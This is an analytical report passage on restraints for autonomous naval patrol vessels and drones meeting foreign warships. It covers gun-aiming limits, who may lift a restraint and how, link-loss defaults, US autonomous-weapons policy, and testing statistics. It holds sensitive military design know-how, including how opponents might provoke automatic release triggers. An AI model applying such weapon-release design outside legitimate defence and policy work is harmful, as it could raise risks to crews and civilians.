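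The United States and China agreed on rules for military aircraft in a 2015 annex to their memorandum on encounters. Officials signed the annex in Beijing and Washington on 15 and 18 September, according to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015). The annex's rules can be compared with ICAO's phases, though it does not follow them.

| Stage | ICAO guidance for civil aircraft | 2015 annex for military aircraft | Number or judgement |
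|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | From behind, with altitude reporting off within at least 37 km | No uncontrolled closing speed | ICAO: number. Annex: judgement |
| Taking position (Phase I) | Left, slightly above and ahead, not closer than 300 m at first | "Safe separation" | ICAO: number. Annex: judgement |
| Identification (Phase II) | Close gently, no nearer than absolutely necessary | "Safe separation"; leave the other aircraft room to manoeuvre | Both: judgement |
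| Breaking away (Phase III) | Gently, in a shallow dive | "Safe separation" | Both: judgement |
| Radio | Emergency frequency of 121.5 MHz; set phrases, said twice, if there is no common language | English on distress frequencies; identity and intentions | ICAO: frequency and phrases. Annex: no duty to talk |
| The intercepted aircraft | Follow the interceptor's instructions | Avoid reckless manoeuvres | ICAO: fixed signals. Annex: judgement |

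Both texts leave the closest and most dangerous part of the intercept to the pilot. Glaser calls this sensible, because the safe distance depends on the circumstances, but adds that it leaves split-second decisions to Chinese fighter pilots who often lack experience. Some of the annex's provisions apply only "if mission permits". For example, an American bomber crossing China's air defence identification zone to assert a right of passage would probably not talk to a Chinese interceptor.

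People disagree about distances even after an encounter. Three accounts of the 2014 encounter with the P-8 put the fighter's closest approach at 20, 30 and 50 feet. On 15 September 2015, the first of the two signing dates, two Chinese fighters crossed about 500 feet in front of an American RC-135 surveillance aircraft. The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft* (2015) reports that the RC-135's crew called the intercept unsafe, but a Pentagon spokesman said there was no indication of a near collision.

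An autonomous interceptor can avoid most of this uncertainty by never entering Phase II. People close in to see markings and weapons, but a camera can zoom in instead. At 300 metres, a 5-degree view is 26 metres wide, and each pixel covers less than 1.5 centimetres. The designer can therefore make ICAO's initial distance a permanent minimum and lose very little.

The dive in Phase III is harmless over empty sea, but if the aircraft has just identified a helicopter near the frigate, the dive may point it at the ship. The monitor should first check the dive against the limits for ships and order a level turn instead if the dive would break them.

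### The legal criticism of the 2015 annex

Kraska and Pedrozo argue in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* that the annex is worse than useless because it restates binding duties in weaker words. Customary law, they say, already requires military aircraft to fly with due regard for the safety of others, but the annex says only that the two sides "should" act consistently with the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. It encourages pilots to communicate but states that they have no obligation to do so. It also calls for each side to keep a safe separation under its own national rules, and Kraska and Pedrozo consider China's rules unlawful.

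They also object to the clause requiring intercepted aircraft to avoid reckless manoeuvres. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and China accused the larger, slower EP-3 of turning into it. They think the clause helps China repeat that accusation by giving both pilots a share of the responsibility.

Their point about the Chicago Convention is weaker than it looks. The Baltic bulletin states that the convention does not bind military aircraft, and the convention's duty of due regard protects civil aircraft. The case for a binding duty between two military aircraft therefore rests on custom, which is easier to dispute than a treaty. Glaser judges the annex more favourably, as the first such rules between the two countries' military aircraft and a way to reduce accidents if both sides follow it strictly.

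The reference to national rules causes designers the most trouble. If each country programs its own safe distance, an American machine might stay 300 metres away while a Chinese one closes to 100, and both would comply with the annex. Duplicated rules cause much less trouble, because a monitor can enforce the stricter version whatever its legal status.

Kraska and Pedrozo argue more broadly that China understands its obligations and chooses not to meet them. If they are right, no wording would have stopped the intercepts, and neither would a hard constraint that China did not want to install.

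### Unsafe intercepts and the MQ-9 collision

The Pentagon's figures give their argument some support. In October 2023, the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300. These counts come from only one side, and "coercive and risky" covers more than near collisions. Still, the rise came well after the annex was signed, and American officials reported fewer such intercepts after the two countries' presidents met in November 2023. This timing suggests that the intercepts had more to do with policy than with poor flying.

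Uncrewed aircraft have also been intercepted. On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a large remotely piloted drone, over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters flew in front of the drone and dumped fuel on it several times before one hit its propeller. The operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after manoeuvring sharply. Two days later, the US military released video from the drone's camera, which showed a fighter spraying fuel as it approached and, after a break in the picture, a bent propeller blade.

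A restraint aboard the MQ-9 could not have prevented the collision. An intercepted aircraft can hold its course, speed and altitude, which is about the most predictable thing a machine can do and the easiest to enforce, but this does not stop another aircraft from hitting it. The MQ-9 could not have escaped either, because it is much slower than a Su-27. A minimum distance built into the Russian fighter would have prevented the collision, provided its pilot could not switch it off.

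### Weapons that aim by steering

Movement limits matter most for weapons that aim by steering. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target, and then dives into it. It has no barrel to turn away, so the gun's keep-out cone has to apply to its direction of flight. A fixed-wing munition also can't rest at a safe angle as a gun can, because it has to keep flying and each lap of its circle points it at the frigate again.

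The ten-second allowance that suits a camera aircraft is therefore too long here. The monitor should block the launch of loitering munitions throughout an encounter. If one is already in the air when the frigate appears, it should fly directly away from the frigate and wait in a figure of eight beyond the range at which the ship's crew would worry. An interlock on the warhead is also worth having, but it will not reassure the crew, who cannot see it.

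Explosive boats raise the same problem on the surface. In October 2000, two men detonated a small boat beside the American destroyer Cole in Aden and killed 17 sailors. Since 2022, Ukraine has sunk and damaged Russian warships with uncrewed boats that steer into them. A captain who sees an uncrewed patrol vessel approaching bow-on now has good reason to suspect an attack, even if its gun is locked and pointing at the sky.

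Warships have tolerated close approaches by crewed boats. In 2020, boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy crossed within 50 yards of the US ship Puller and within 10 yards of the bow of the cutter Maui. The American crews used radio, horns and loudhailers for about an hour before the Iranians answered and moved off, according to Seapower's *Navy Issues 100-Meter Standoff Warning in Central Command AOR*. The Navy then warned vessels in the region to keep at least 100 metres away. A boat at 30 knots covers that distance in six or seven seconds, so it is far too short for an autonomous vessel meant to look harmless.

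The vessel can use the same kinds of limit as the aircraft, with its bow in place of the nose. At 15 knots it takes 20 minutes to cover 5 nautical miles, so it has time to act. The main obstacle is that the collision regulations require it to hold course and speed for a frigate crossing from the left, which produces a steady bearing and a shrinking range, exactly the signs of an attack. That duty begins only when there is a risk of collision, so the vessel can turn early, while the frigate is still several miles away, and announce by radio that it will pass astern.

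## Deciding when a restraint may be lifted, and by whom

An autonomous patrol vessel that can never aim its gun cannot defend itself or a ship it is escorting. The encounter agreements do not require a permanent restraint. Article VIII of the 1989 agreement in the United Nations Treaty Series preserves "individual or collective self-defense", and "collective" extends this to an ally's ship. Designers therefore need a way to lift a restraint, and navies must name a release authority, the person or command entitled to lift it.

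A release should free as little as possible. If an operator needs a more precise track of the frigate, the order should free the radar and leave the gun locked. An order that lets the gun turn should not also let it fire. Each order should name one contact and expire after a set time. The statement *R* in the aiming formula then becomes

R(i, j, t) is true only if a valid order names contact i and restraint j, and t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₀ + T

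where *t₀* is the time of the order and *T* is its duration.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows why the order lifting a restraint has to name a contact. In its example, a drone swarm sets off to attack a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the original approval still covers single tanks found in the area. Contacts at sea can get mixed up in the same way. If the radar loses the named frigate and then finds two ships near her last position, the release should lapse, because nobody has made a decision about either ship.

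### Four release designs

Suppose the patrol vessel is 4 kilometres from the frigate, with its own gun raised and facing away, when the frigate's gun swings round and points at it. The frigate's crew may only be using the gun's camera to read the vessel's number, in which case they turn the gun away after a minute. Or they may be hostile, in which case they open fire after 30 seconds and the first shell lands about five seconds later. The vessel cannot tell which is happening until the frigate fires.

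| Design | Time to release | Harm if it releases wrongly | Harm if it fails to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in peacetime | Hours or days, in port | Very unlikely to happen, because a release takes a refit | Loss of the vessel or the ship it escorts |
| Human order for each case | About 30 seconds | One gun aimed at one ship | The same loss, if the attack is faster than the operator |
| Command-wide change of state | Minutes or hours to order, then no delay | Every vessel in the area is free to aim | Every vessel in the area is still restrained when a surprise attack begins |
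| Automatic release on detecting an attack | About 5 seconds | A gun aimed with no person involved, possibly on many vessels with the same fault | Loss of the vessel, if its sensors miss the attack |

A vessel that never releases its restraint in peacetime keeps its gun raised in both versions of the encounter, reports what it sees and tries to leave. The navy can lift the restraint only in port, where technicians fit a missing part such as the motor that turns the gun mount. The harmless encounter ends quietly, but in the hostile one the vessel may sink without having aimed at anybody. Such rigid limits can still make a clash less deadly. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly border clashes from 2020 onwards, but the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms.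 But both armies had accepted those limits, while the frigate here can shoot.

If a person has to order each release, the sequence could be:

1. The vessel detects that the frigate's gun is pointing at it and sends an operator the video and the radar track (5 seconds).
2. The operator decides whether self-defence justifies a release (20 seconds).
3. The operator sends a signed order that names the frigate (3 seconds).
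4. The monitor checks the order and unlocks the mount, and the gun turns (4 seconds).

These assumed times add up to 32 seconds. In the hostile version, the gun is pointing at the frigate three seconds before the first shell lands. A nervous operator who follows the same steps in the harmless version aims the gun at a crew who were reading a number. The outcome depends almost entirely on the 20 seconds of human judgement, which a satellite delay or a second alarm on the operator's screen could easily use up. The vessel's gun could do little against a frigate, so a release would be more useful against a small boat, which the gun can stop and which covers about 500 metres in 32 seconds at 30 knots.

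Under a command-wide change of state, a more senior officer makes the decision, and makes it earlier. Staff officers propose the change for an area and a period, the commander approves it, and headquarters sends a signed order that each vessel checks and acknowledges. Similarly, under the US standing rules of engagement, a senior authority can declare a foreign force hostile, after which American units may attack it without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. If the commander lifted the aiming restraint yesterday, the vessel's mission software may train the gun on the frigate within four seconds in both versions; otherwise the gun stays up in both, whatever the frigate is doing.

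This design is also weakest at the start of a war. CNAS argues that in naval warfare with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins, so a surprise attack would probably arrive before the order does. The command-wide order would work better if it changed who may release a restraint. In calm times only fleet headquarters might hold that authority, and in a crisis the commander could pass it down to the operators, but every gun would stay locked until somebody names a contact.

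Automatic release removes the human delay. The vessel's cameras detect a muzzle flash, its radar picks up the shell, the monitor confirms that both point to the frigate as the source, and the gun turns. That takes about five seconds, so the gun finishes turning at roughly the same time as the shell arrives. The gun couldn't have shot down that shell, but the vessel gains a chance to shoot back before the second or third round.

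In the harmless version, the gun stays up as long as only an attack, not the threat of one, can release it. If a designer also lets the vessel release its gun when someone aims at it, the frigate can trigger the release just by pointing the camera on its gun mount at the vessel. If two vessels have this trigger, a single fault on either one could lead both to release their guns.

Even a trigger limited to real attacks will sometimes fire on false data. In August 1964, in the Gulf of Tonkin, bad weather and false radar echoes helped convince the crews of two American destroyers that torpedo boats were attacking them. CNAS notes that the attack appears to have been imaginary, but it drew the United States into direct warfare with North Vietnam. An autonomous fleet that made 100 patrols a year, with 200 contacts on each, would meet 20,000 contacts a year. If its detector wrongly reported an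 attack for one contact in 10,000, it would release a gun by mistake twice a year. If a real attack came once in ten years, 20 out of every 21 releases would be mistakes.

An opponent can also trigger a release on purpose. CNAS uses the term "stimulative intelligence" for provoking an uncrewed craft to learn how its makers programmed it. An automatic rule is easier to learn than an operator's judgement because it responds the same way each time.

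### Letting the other side shoot first

A captain with 200 people aboard may fire early because waiting could get people killed. An empty vessel can wait until a shell hits it. By then no one has to infer hostile intent, and the vessel can send its recordings ashore while it sinks. Its government then has hours or days to choose a response. By this argument, the patrol vessel doesn't need a fast way to lift its restraint.

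Losing an uncrewed craft can also be a smaller step towards war than losing a crewed one. CNAS calls uncrewed platforms a possible "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, because a state can destroy one to make a point without killing anybody. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he had been told might kill 150 people, writing that it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States did not use armed force against Russia after the MQ-9 loss in 2023 either. But two cases involving one country don't establish a rule. CNAS lists a state's reaction to losing an uncrewed craft among the things other states cannot verify, since it depends on intentions that may change.

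A rough calculation favours waiting when the vessel is alone. Suppose each vessel costs $30 million and automatic release would save it in half of real attacks. With one attack every ten years, automatic release saves $1.5 million a year on average. It also produces two mistaken releases a year, so it is worth having only if each mistake costs less than $750,000. A mistake that leads a frigate to open fire, or that kills one of the frigate's sailors, costs far more.

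A vessel's military role is a stronger objection to this argument than its price. The drone that Iran shot down cost well over $100 million, and its loss still did not lead to a strike. But if a few large uncrewed ships carry much of a fleet's missiles, losing them in the first minutes of a battle could decide it, and a navy would be reluctant to accept that for the sake of a principle. Foreign crews may also harass a vessel more often if they know it will not react.

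An opponent's first hostile act may be to seize the vessel rather than fire on it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. In August 2022 an Iranian ship began towing a small American sail-driven drone in the Persian Gulf and let it go after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Both drones were unarmed, but anyone who captured the patrol vessel would gain a working gun, its radar software and perhaps the codes that authorise a release. Even so, shooting at boarders would mean killing people to protect equipment, so the vessel should instead erase its codes, disable the gun and call for help.

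The argument fails for escort duty, because the first strike may hit people. A missile flying just above the waves at 280 metres per second comes into view at about 25 kilometres, which leaves 90 seconds, enough for a 32-second human release. A missile at 800 metres per second leaves only 31 seconds, which is too short. The navy can save time by giving release authority to the captain of an escorted warship, who can see the threat and reach the vessel by short-range radio. It could also allow automatic release against incoming missiles only, since a missile has no crew to frighten or kill, but the gun must still not sweep across the warship as it turns.

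### Whether a state may use force to protect an empty ship

The UN Charter permits self-defence when an "armed attack" occurs. In 1986 the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from less serious uses of force, and in 2003 it left open whether mining a single crewed warship could count as one. A lawyer who follows the court's approach could argue that sinking an uncrewed patrol boat falls below the threshold, and that towing one away certainly does. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, which makes the number of people aboard irrelevant at this stage.

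A crew matters more to how much force the defender may use. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and killing a helicopter's crew to save an uncrewed boat that the navy can replace is hard to justify. Such force is easier to justify if the boat is protecting someone, or if its loss would clearly begin a larger attack. An algorithm on the boat is poorly placed to judge whether either condition holds.

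American rules also make self-defence an obligation as well as a right, and unit commanders must defend both their unit and other US forces nearby. An uncrewed vessel cannot hold that obligation, so it falls on an officer elsewhere, who can meet it only if the vessel is designed so that its restraint can be lifted. If the vessel patrols alone, the officer can reasonably decide that the obligation does not require saving it. But a navy that sends the same vessel to protect a crewed ship, with a gun whose restraint nobody can lift at sea, has arguably given the officer a duty they cannot carry out.

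### Aiming on purpose

Commanders sometimes threaten another crew deliberately. A captain may illuminate an approaching aircraft with fire-control radar, or train a gun on a speedboat, to show that the next step is to shoot. In May 2021 the US cutter Maui fired about 30 warning shots at Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, and the boats moved away. The US standing rules call for a warning when time and circumstances permit. If a machine could never threaten anyone, its operators would have no option between a radio call and an attack.

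The hard constraint should therefore prevent the vessel's software from aiming unless a person orders it. The software may request a release from an operator but cannot grant one, because the operator's order goes straight to the monitor.

The agreements limit such orders to different degrees. CUES is only advice, so it leaves room for a deliberate warning. INCSEA's "shall not" has no exception for warnings, so an American operator who aims at a Russian ship needs a justification in self-defence. Under Article II of the 1989 agreement in the United Nations Treaty Series, the two sides must also resolve incidents arising from the activities it covers, such as harmful laser use, without "the threat or use of force". Aiming a gun in reply to a laser would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. An operator who aims as a warning could still adapt the agreement's notification procedure for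 lasers, announcing the act and its reason by radio before moving the gun.

Allowing ordered acts creates a loophole. A government could order its vessel to aim at a frigate and then blame a malfunction. An officer could also issue a standing order before the patrol, such as "aim at any warship that comes within two miles". The aiming would then count as an ordered act even though the software chose the ship.

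The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains a definition that helps close this second gap. It lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flotilla, but not a general class or type of target. A monitor can apply the same test to releases, accepting an order for the frigate it is tracking now and rejecting one for "any warship".

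No design can stop a government from ordering a threat and then denying it, but that government could do the same with a crewed ship. The restraint exists to prevent accidents. A reliable restraint also makes the denial less convincing, because foreign navies that trust it will assume that somebody ordered the gun to aim.

Lifting a restraint can look threatening before the gun points at anyone. A nearby frigate's crew may reasonably take a barrel coming down from 60 degrees, or a canvas cover coming off, as preparation to shoot. If 20 vessels lower their guns in the same hour after a command-wide order, a foreign navy may fear a general attack and be tempted to strike first. Designers can avoid much of this with an electrical release that leaves the gun raised until someone orders it to aim, which adds a delay of about four seconds. Lowering the gun while it still points away can then serve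 as a warning, less alarming than pointing it at the frigate's bridge.

### When the link fails or the data conflict

When the vessel loses contact with its operators, the restraints should stay on, and any release should end when its time runs out. The gun goes to its raised position, the radar returns to navigation mode, the small aircraft comes home by a wide route, and the vessel leaves the encounter while obeying the collision regulations. Rain, a wet antenna or a busy satellite can break the link, so the vessel should never treat the loss of contact as evidence of an attack, even though an attacker might begin by jamming the link.

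If the gun stays locked whenever the link is lost, a frigate can keep it locked for as long as it jams the link. The opposite default would be worse, because every satellite fault would unlock a gun that nobody was supervising. For escort duty, a short-range radio or laser link to the escorted ship gives the operators a second path that is harder to jam.

A release needs a duration that suits its purpose. Ten minutes is probably enough for a single contact, and an operator who is still in touch can renew the release. If a release lasted until someone cancelled it, a broken link would make it permanent.

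The frigate's crew also need to know that nobody is in control. CNAS recommends creating a way for uncrewed craft to indicate this. Ships already show two red lights at night or two black balls by day to signal that they are "not under command", but this means that they cannot manoeuvre to keep out of the way. A patrol vessel that has lost its link can usually still steer, so the signal would mislead other ships about who must give way. A recorded radio message is better for now. It could identify the vessel, state that it has lost contact with its controllers, and give its course and the position of its gun.

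Sensors may disagree about whether an attack is under way or where the frigate is. The safest rule is that any one sensor can keep the restraint on, but all must agree to lift it. The monitor therefore applies the keep-out cone to every position that either the radar or the cameras report, and it releases the restraint automatically only if both detect an attack from the same contact. If each sensor detects 95% of attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 1% of suspicious events, requiring both to agree cuts false reports to 0.01% and detection to about 90%. These combined figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. Fog blinds a camera but not a radar, whereas an exploding flare may cause false reports from both a camera and an infrared sensor.

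If one officer orders the gun released and another orders the restraint restored, the monitor should follow the order to restore it, whichever arrived first. The officer who wanted the release can resend the order in seconds after the two have talked, but once a frigate's crew has seen the gun swing towards them, nobody can undo that.

### What American policy requires

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that American policy did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and the 2023 revision kept that approach. The revised directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague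 because the right level changes with the situation.

The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before use. A weapon that defends an uncrewed vessel, such as the patrol vessel, against "materiel targets" under an operator's supervision is exempt. A similar exemption for crewed ships covers only the interception of time-critical or saturation attacks, a limit that does not apply to uncrewed vessels. The 2012 version of the directive exempted only the defence of crewed platforms and installations.

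A designer could therefore give the patrol vessel automatic release and automatic fire without asking the most senior officials, although legal review and ordinary testing would still apply. This seems backwards, because an empty vessel has less need than a crewed ship to shoot quickly, and a frigate counts as a materiel target even though it has people in it. But the weapon must be "supervised", which means operators must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. They cannot do so when the link is down, so the vessel no longer fits the exemption and its automatic fire should switch off. The directive separately requires a weapon to end the engagement or ask for further instructions if it cannot keep to its operator's intentions.

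Encounter restraints mostly fall outside the directive. It is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force used against something the commander did not intend to attack, and a gun that follows a frigate without firing has used no force. It also does not cover unarmed platforms, such as an unarmed uncrewed aircraft that dives at a ship. It states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so each navy can decide whether to use the "never in peacetime" design. Its testing rules are more helpful, because they require separate tests for each new operating state of a weapon and may require retesting the whole system if the way it moves between states changes. "Released" and "restrained" are two such states, so adding a release late in a programme could be expensive.

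The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. A revised text could change the exemption for uncrewed vessels, so a designer should check the version in force before relying on it.

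The memorandum calls for systems that respect the chain of command, and a release that only a named officer can order fits that aim. It also says no company may be able to block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A manufacturer could still build the monitor, but it could not keep the release codes or decide which contacts a gun may point at.

Congress may add firmer requirements. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe manual control and records of how a weapon selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon interprets "near miss" broadly enough, that record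 would include a gun swinging towards a foreign frigate without firing.

Rules for lifting a restraint are useful only if someone enforces them. The 2023 directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive its senior reviews when military need is urgent, and Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make the reviews transparent. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that weapons projects using AI do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office responsible for those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

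The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that gives its planners deadlines. The command could write one release procedure for every service's uncrewed craft. If each programme writes its own, an operator who changes vessels may find that an order that unlocked only a radar on the first unlocks a gun on the second.

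## Proving that the restraints hold, to oneself and to other navies

Once a navy has fitted the monitors and settled who may order a release, it still needs evidence that the patrol vessel will not aim its gun at the next frigate it meets. The navy's engineers can read the software, test the gun mount and sail the vessel past friendly ships. The frigate's navy can do none of this and has to judge the vessel by its conduct at sea.

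### What engineers can prove and what they must measure

A proof about a monitor shows that the gun never points at the frigate if certain conditions hold. For the gun mount, the tracking error and braking delay must not exceed the values used to size the keep-out cone, and the braking must not be weaker than the value used. Engineers can prove that the result follows from these conditions because the monitor is a short program that does one calculation.

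They can also prove facts about the release logic with a model checker, a program that works through every state another program can reach. If the logic depends on 20 yes-or-no values, such as whether the link is up and whether the order names this frigate, there are about a million combinations, and a computer can check them all in seconds. Nobody can do the same for mission software that takes in camera images, because there are far too many possible images.

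The conditions are facts about machinery and weather, so engineers have to measure them.

| Claim | How the navy can establish it | What could make it false later |
|---|---|---|
| No sequence of messages unlocks the gun without a valid order | Proof | Someone steals the code that signs orders |
| The barrel stops outside the cone if all the conditions hold | Proof | An error in translating the proof into working software |
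| The brake slows the mount fast enough | Measurement on the mount | Wear, ice or salt |
| The direction error stays below 1.5 degrees | Sea trials against a ship with a known position | Heavy rain, jamming or a second ship close by |
| A foreign crew does not take the vessel for an attacker | Trials with human crews | A crew with different training or a recent scare |

The monitor can check some of the proof's assumptions at sea. Each time the gun stops, for example, the monitor can measure how quickly the mount slowed. If the mount brakes more weakly than the proof assumes, the monitor can widen the cone and report that the brake needs attention.

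### Searching simulated encounters for violations

Engineers can use a simulator to hunt for the worst encounters, with the robustness scores that measure how nearly a run breaks a formula. The hunt has four steps:

1. Engineers describe an encounter with a list of numbers, such as the frigate's range, course and speed, the height of the waves and the moment at which the radar loses her.
2. The simulator runs the encounter and records the lowest score, which for the gun is the smallest margin between the barrel's angle and its limit.
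3. A search program changes the numbers in whatever direction lowers the score, and runs the encounter again.
4. If the score falls below zero, the engineers have found a violation. They correct the fault and keep the encounter as a permanent test.

Suppose the first run ends with the barrel 6 degrees outside the cone. The search might then bring the frigate closer, which reduces the margin to 3 degrees. Next it might make the patrol vessel turn just as the radar drops out, which puts the barrel 2 degrees inside the cone. A human tester might never have tried that combination.

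The search is designed to find bad encounters, so the number of violations it finds is not an estimate of how often violations would happen on patrol. To estimate that rate, engineers need a separate set of encounters drawn at random, with each type as common as they expect it to be on patrol.

### What 30,000 clean encounters support

If the vessel violates its restraint in a fraction *p* of encounters, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* random encounters is

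(1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 30,000, this comes to just under 5%. A vessel with that failure rate or higher would pass the test by luck less than once in 20 attempts, so the navy can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, *n* encounters without a failure show with the same confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

A navy that finds one violation in 30,000 encounters can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300. It would need about 47,400 encounters with a single violation to get back to 1 in 10,000. Engineers will usually correct the fault and start again with fresh encounters, which is reasonable, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If the corrections leave the true rate at 1 in 10,000, the vessel has a better than one in five chance of passing at least one of five attempts. The navy should therefore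 record the failed attempts along with the successful one.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. A fleet that meets 20,000 contacts a year could mistakenly point a gun at two of them without contradicting the test results. To support a rate of one mistake in ten years, the navy would need 600,000 error-free encounters.

The figure applies only to encounters like those tested. If one real encounter in 100 involves fog and a crowd of fishing boats, and the vessel always fails in those conditions, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 100. A simulator that never combines the two will not reveal this, however many clean runs the navy has. Conditions that are rare in the tests cause a milder version of the same problem. If only 300 of the 30,000 encounters include heavy rain, the clean result supports only a failure rate below 1 in 100 in heavy rain. Extra runs also don't help if the simulator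 is wrong. If its simulated radar never confuses two ships, the tests will not show what the monitor does when a real radar confuses them.

Running 30,000 live encounters at ten a day would take more than eight years. A month of live trials, or 300 encounters, supports a rate below 1 in 100 on its own. Live trials therefore serve mainly to check the simulator. Engineers repeat some simulated encounters at sea, compare the track errors and braking distances with the predictions, and correct the simulator where they differ.

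### Live trials with an independent receiver

In a live trial, the patrol vessel meets a friendly frigate that carries recording instruments. A long-lens camera films the gun, and a warning receiver records every radar pulse. The people who keep these recordings should not work for the vessel's builder, and the instruments should share nothing with the vessel. If a technician has set the mount's zero position 8 degrees off, the vessel's log will show the barrel pointing 20 degrees away from the frigate when the true angle is 12 degrees, and the monitor will have the same error.

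Testers can check the dwell limit by counting the pulses that reach the receiver. A navigation radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second and sweeps past the frigate in 10 milliseconds delivers about ten strong pulses per turn. At that pulse rate, the limit of 50 milliseconds in any 2.5 seconds allows 50 pulses. Close to the vessel, the receiver also picks up leakage from outside the main beam, so the testers have to count only pulses above a set strength.

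The testers should cause faults deliberately. They can switch off the radar in mid-encounter, report a false position for the frigate or leave a gunnery-exercise setting on. They can also record a valid release order and resend it the next day, when the monitor should reject it as expired. Each fault shows whether the backup action works and how it looks from the frigate.

### Crews as judges

No instrument can measure whether a pass looked threatening, so the navy needs trained people to judge it. Navies already train crews for encounters. After navies adopted CUES in 2014, officers of the US destroyer Wayne E. Meyer reviewed the code and practised scenarios that included the danger signal of five short blasts and radio calls on channel 16, according to U.S. 7th Fleet's *7th Fleet Ships Emphasize CUES Training* (2014). A crew with that training could sit in a frigate's operations room and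 judge the patrol vessel and its aircraft as they go past.

The observing crew should not know which kind of pass they are watching. The uncrewed patrol vessel should make some passes with its restraints on, a crewed boat should make others on the same track, and a boat whose crew have orders to imitate an attack should make the rest. Comparing the first two kinds would show how much of any alarm comes from the track and how much from the absence of people aboard. The imitation attacks would show whether the observing crew are paying attention. At set moments, the testers can ask the officer of the watch what he or she would do next, for example keep watching, call by radio or bring a weapon to readiness. The answers are more useful than a general opinion of how threatening the pass felt.

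If the crew would have readied a weapon in 3 of 60 restrained passes, the best estimate of the rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Trials of this size can identify some alarming manoeuvres but can't rule out others. The crews judging the passes also know that nobody will shoot at them, so they are probably calmer than a crew in the Strait of Hormuz. Inviting crews from allied navies would at least add judges with different training and equipment.

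### Testing again after an update

After an update to the mission software, the monitor's proof still holds, but the earlier test statistics may no longer apply. A new planner may take the vessel closer to other ships, into situations that were rare in the earlier tests. If the navy updates the planner every month, a fleet with 20,000 encounters a year has about 1,700 with each version, which is enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 550. Most of the evidence for each version therefore has to come from simulation.

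After each update, engineers should rerun every encounter that ever caused a violation, then run a new search and test a new random sample. If the update changes the monitor, the mount or the radar, they also have to repeat the relevant proofs and sea trials. Each vessel should report which version it is running, because a clean record for one version may hide a fault in another.

Navies will be tempted to skip some of this testing. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warn in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that states may shorten testing because they believe their rivals are doing so. They suggest that governments publish how they test military AI without revealing what the systems can do, though they note that rivals could learn from this to build more effective weapons. For encounter restraints this drawback is small, because a navy benefits when its rival's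 guns are less likely to point at its ships by mistake.

### Why a rival cannot inspect the code

A government that let foreign inspectors read its monitor's code would show them the limits, the margins and possibly a fault they could exploit. Even then, the inspectors could not easily confirm that the vessel runs the same code, and the owner could replace it by satellite after they left. Horowitz and Scharre call this a major hurdle for arms control, but point out that other countries can observe how an autonomous craft behaves without seeing its code.

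CNAS used this difference to sort possible commitments in its 2024 report. Other states can check commitments about where a craft is, how it moves, how it routinely behaves around other ships, what markings and lights it carries and, for some craft, whether it is armed. They can also check the information it broadcasts against their own radar. They cannot readily check whether a person or a program is steering, which state owns the craft, whether a contractor operates it, or how it will respond to an attack.

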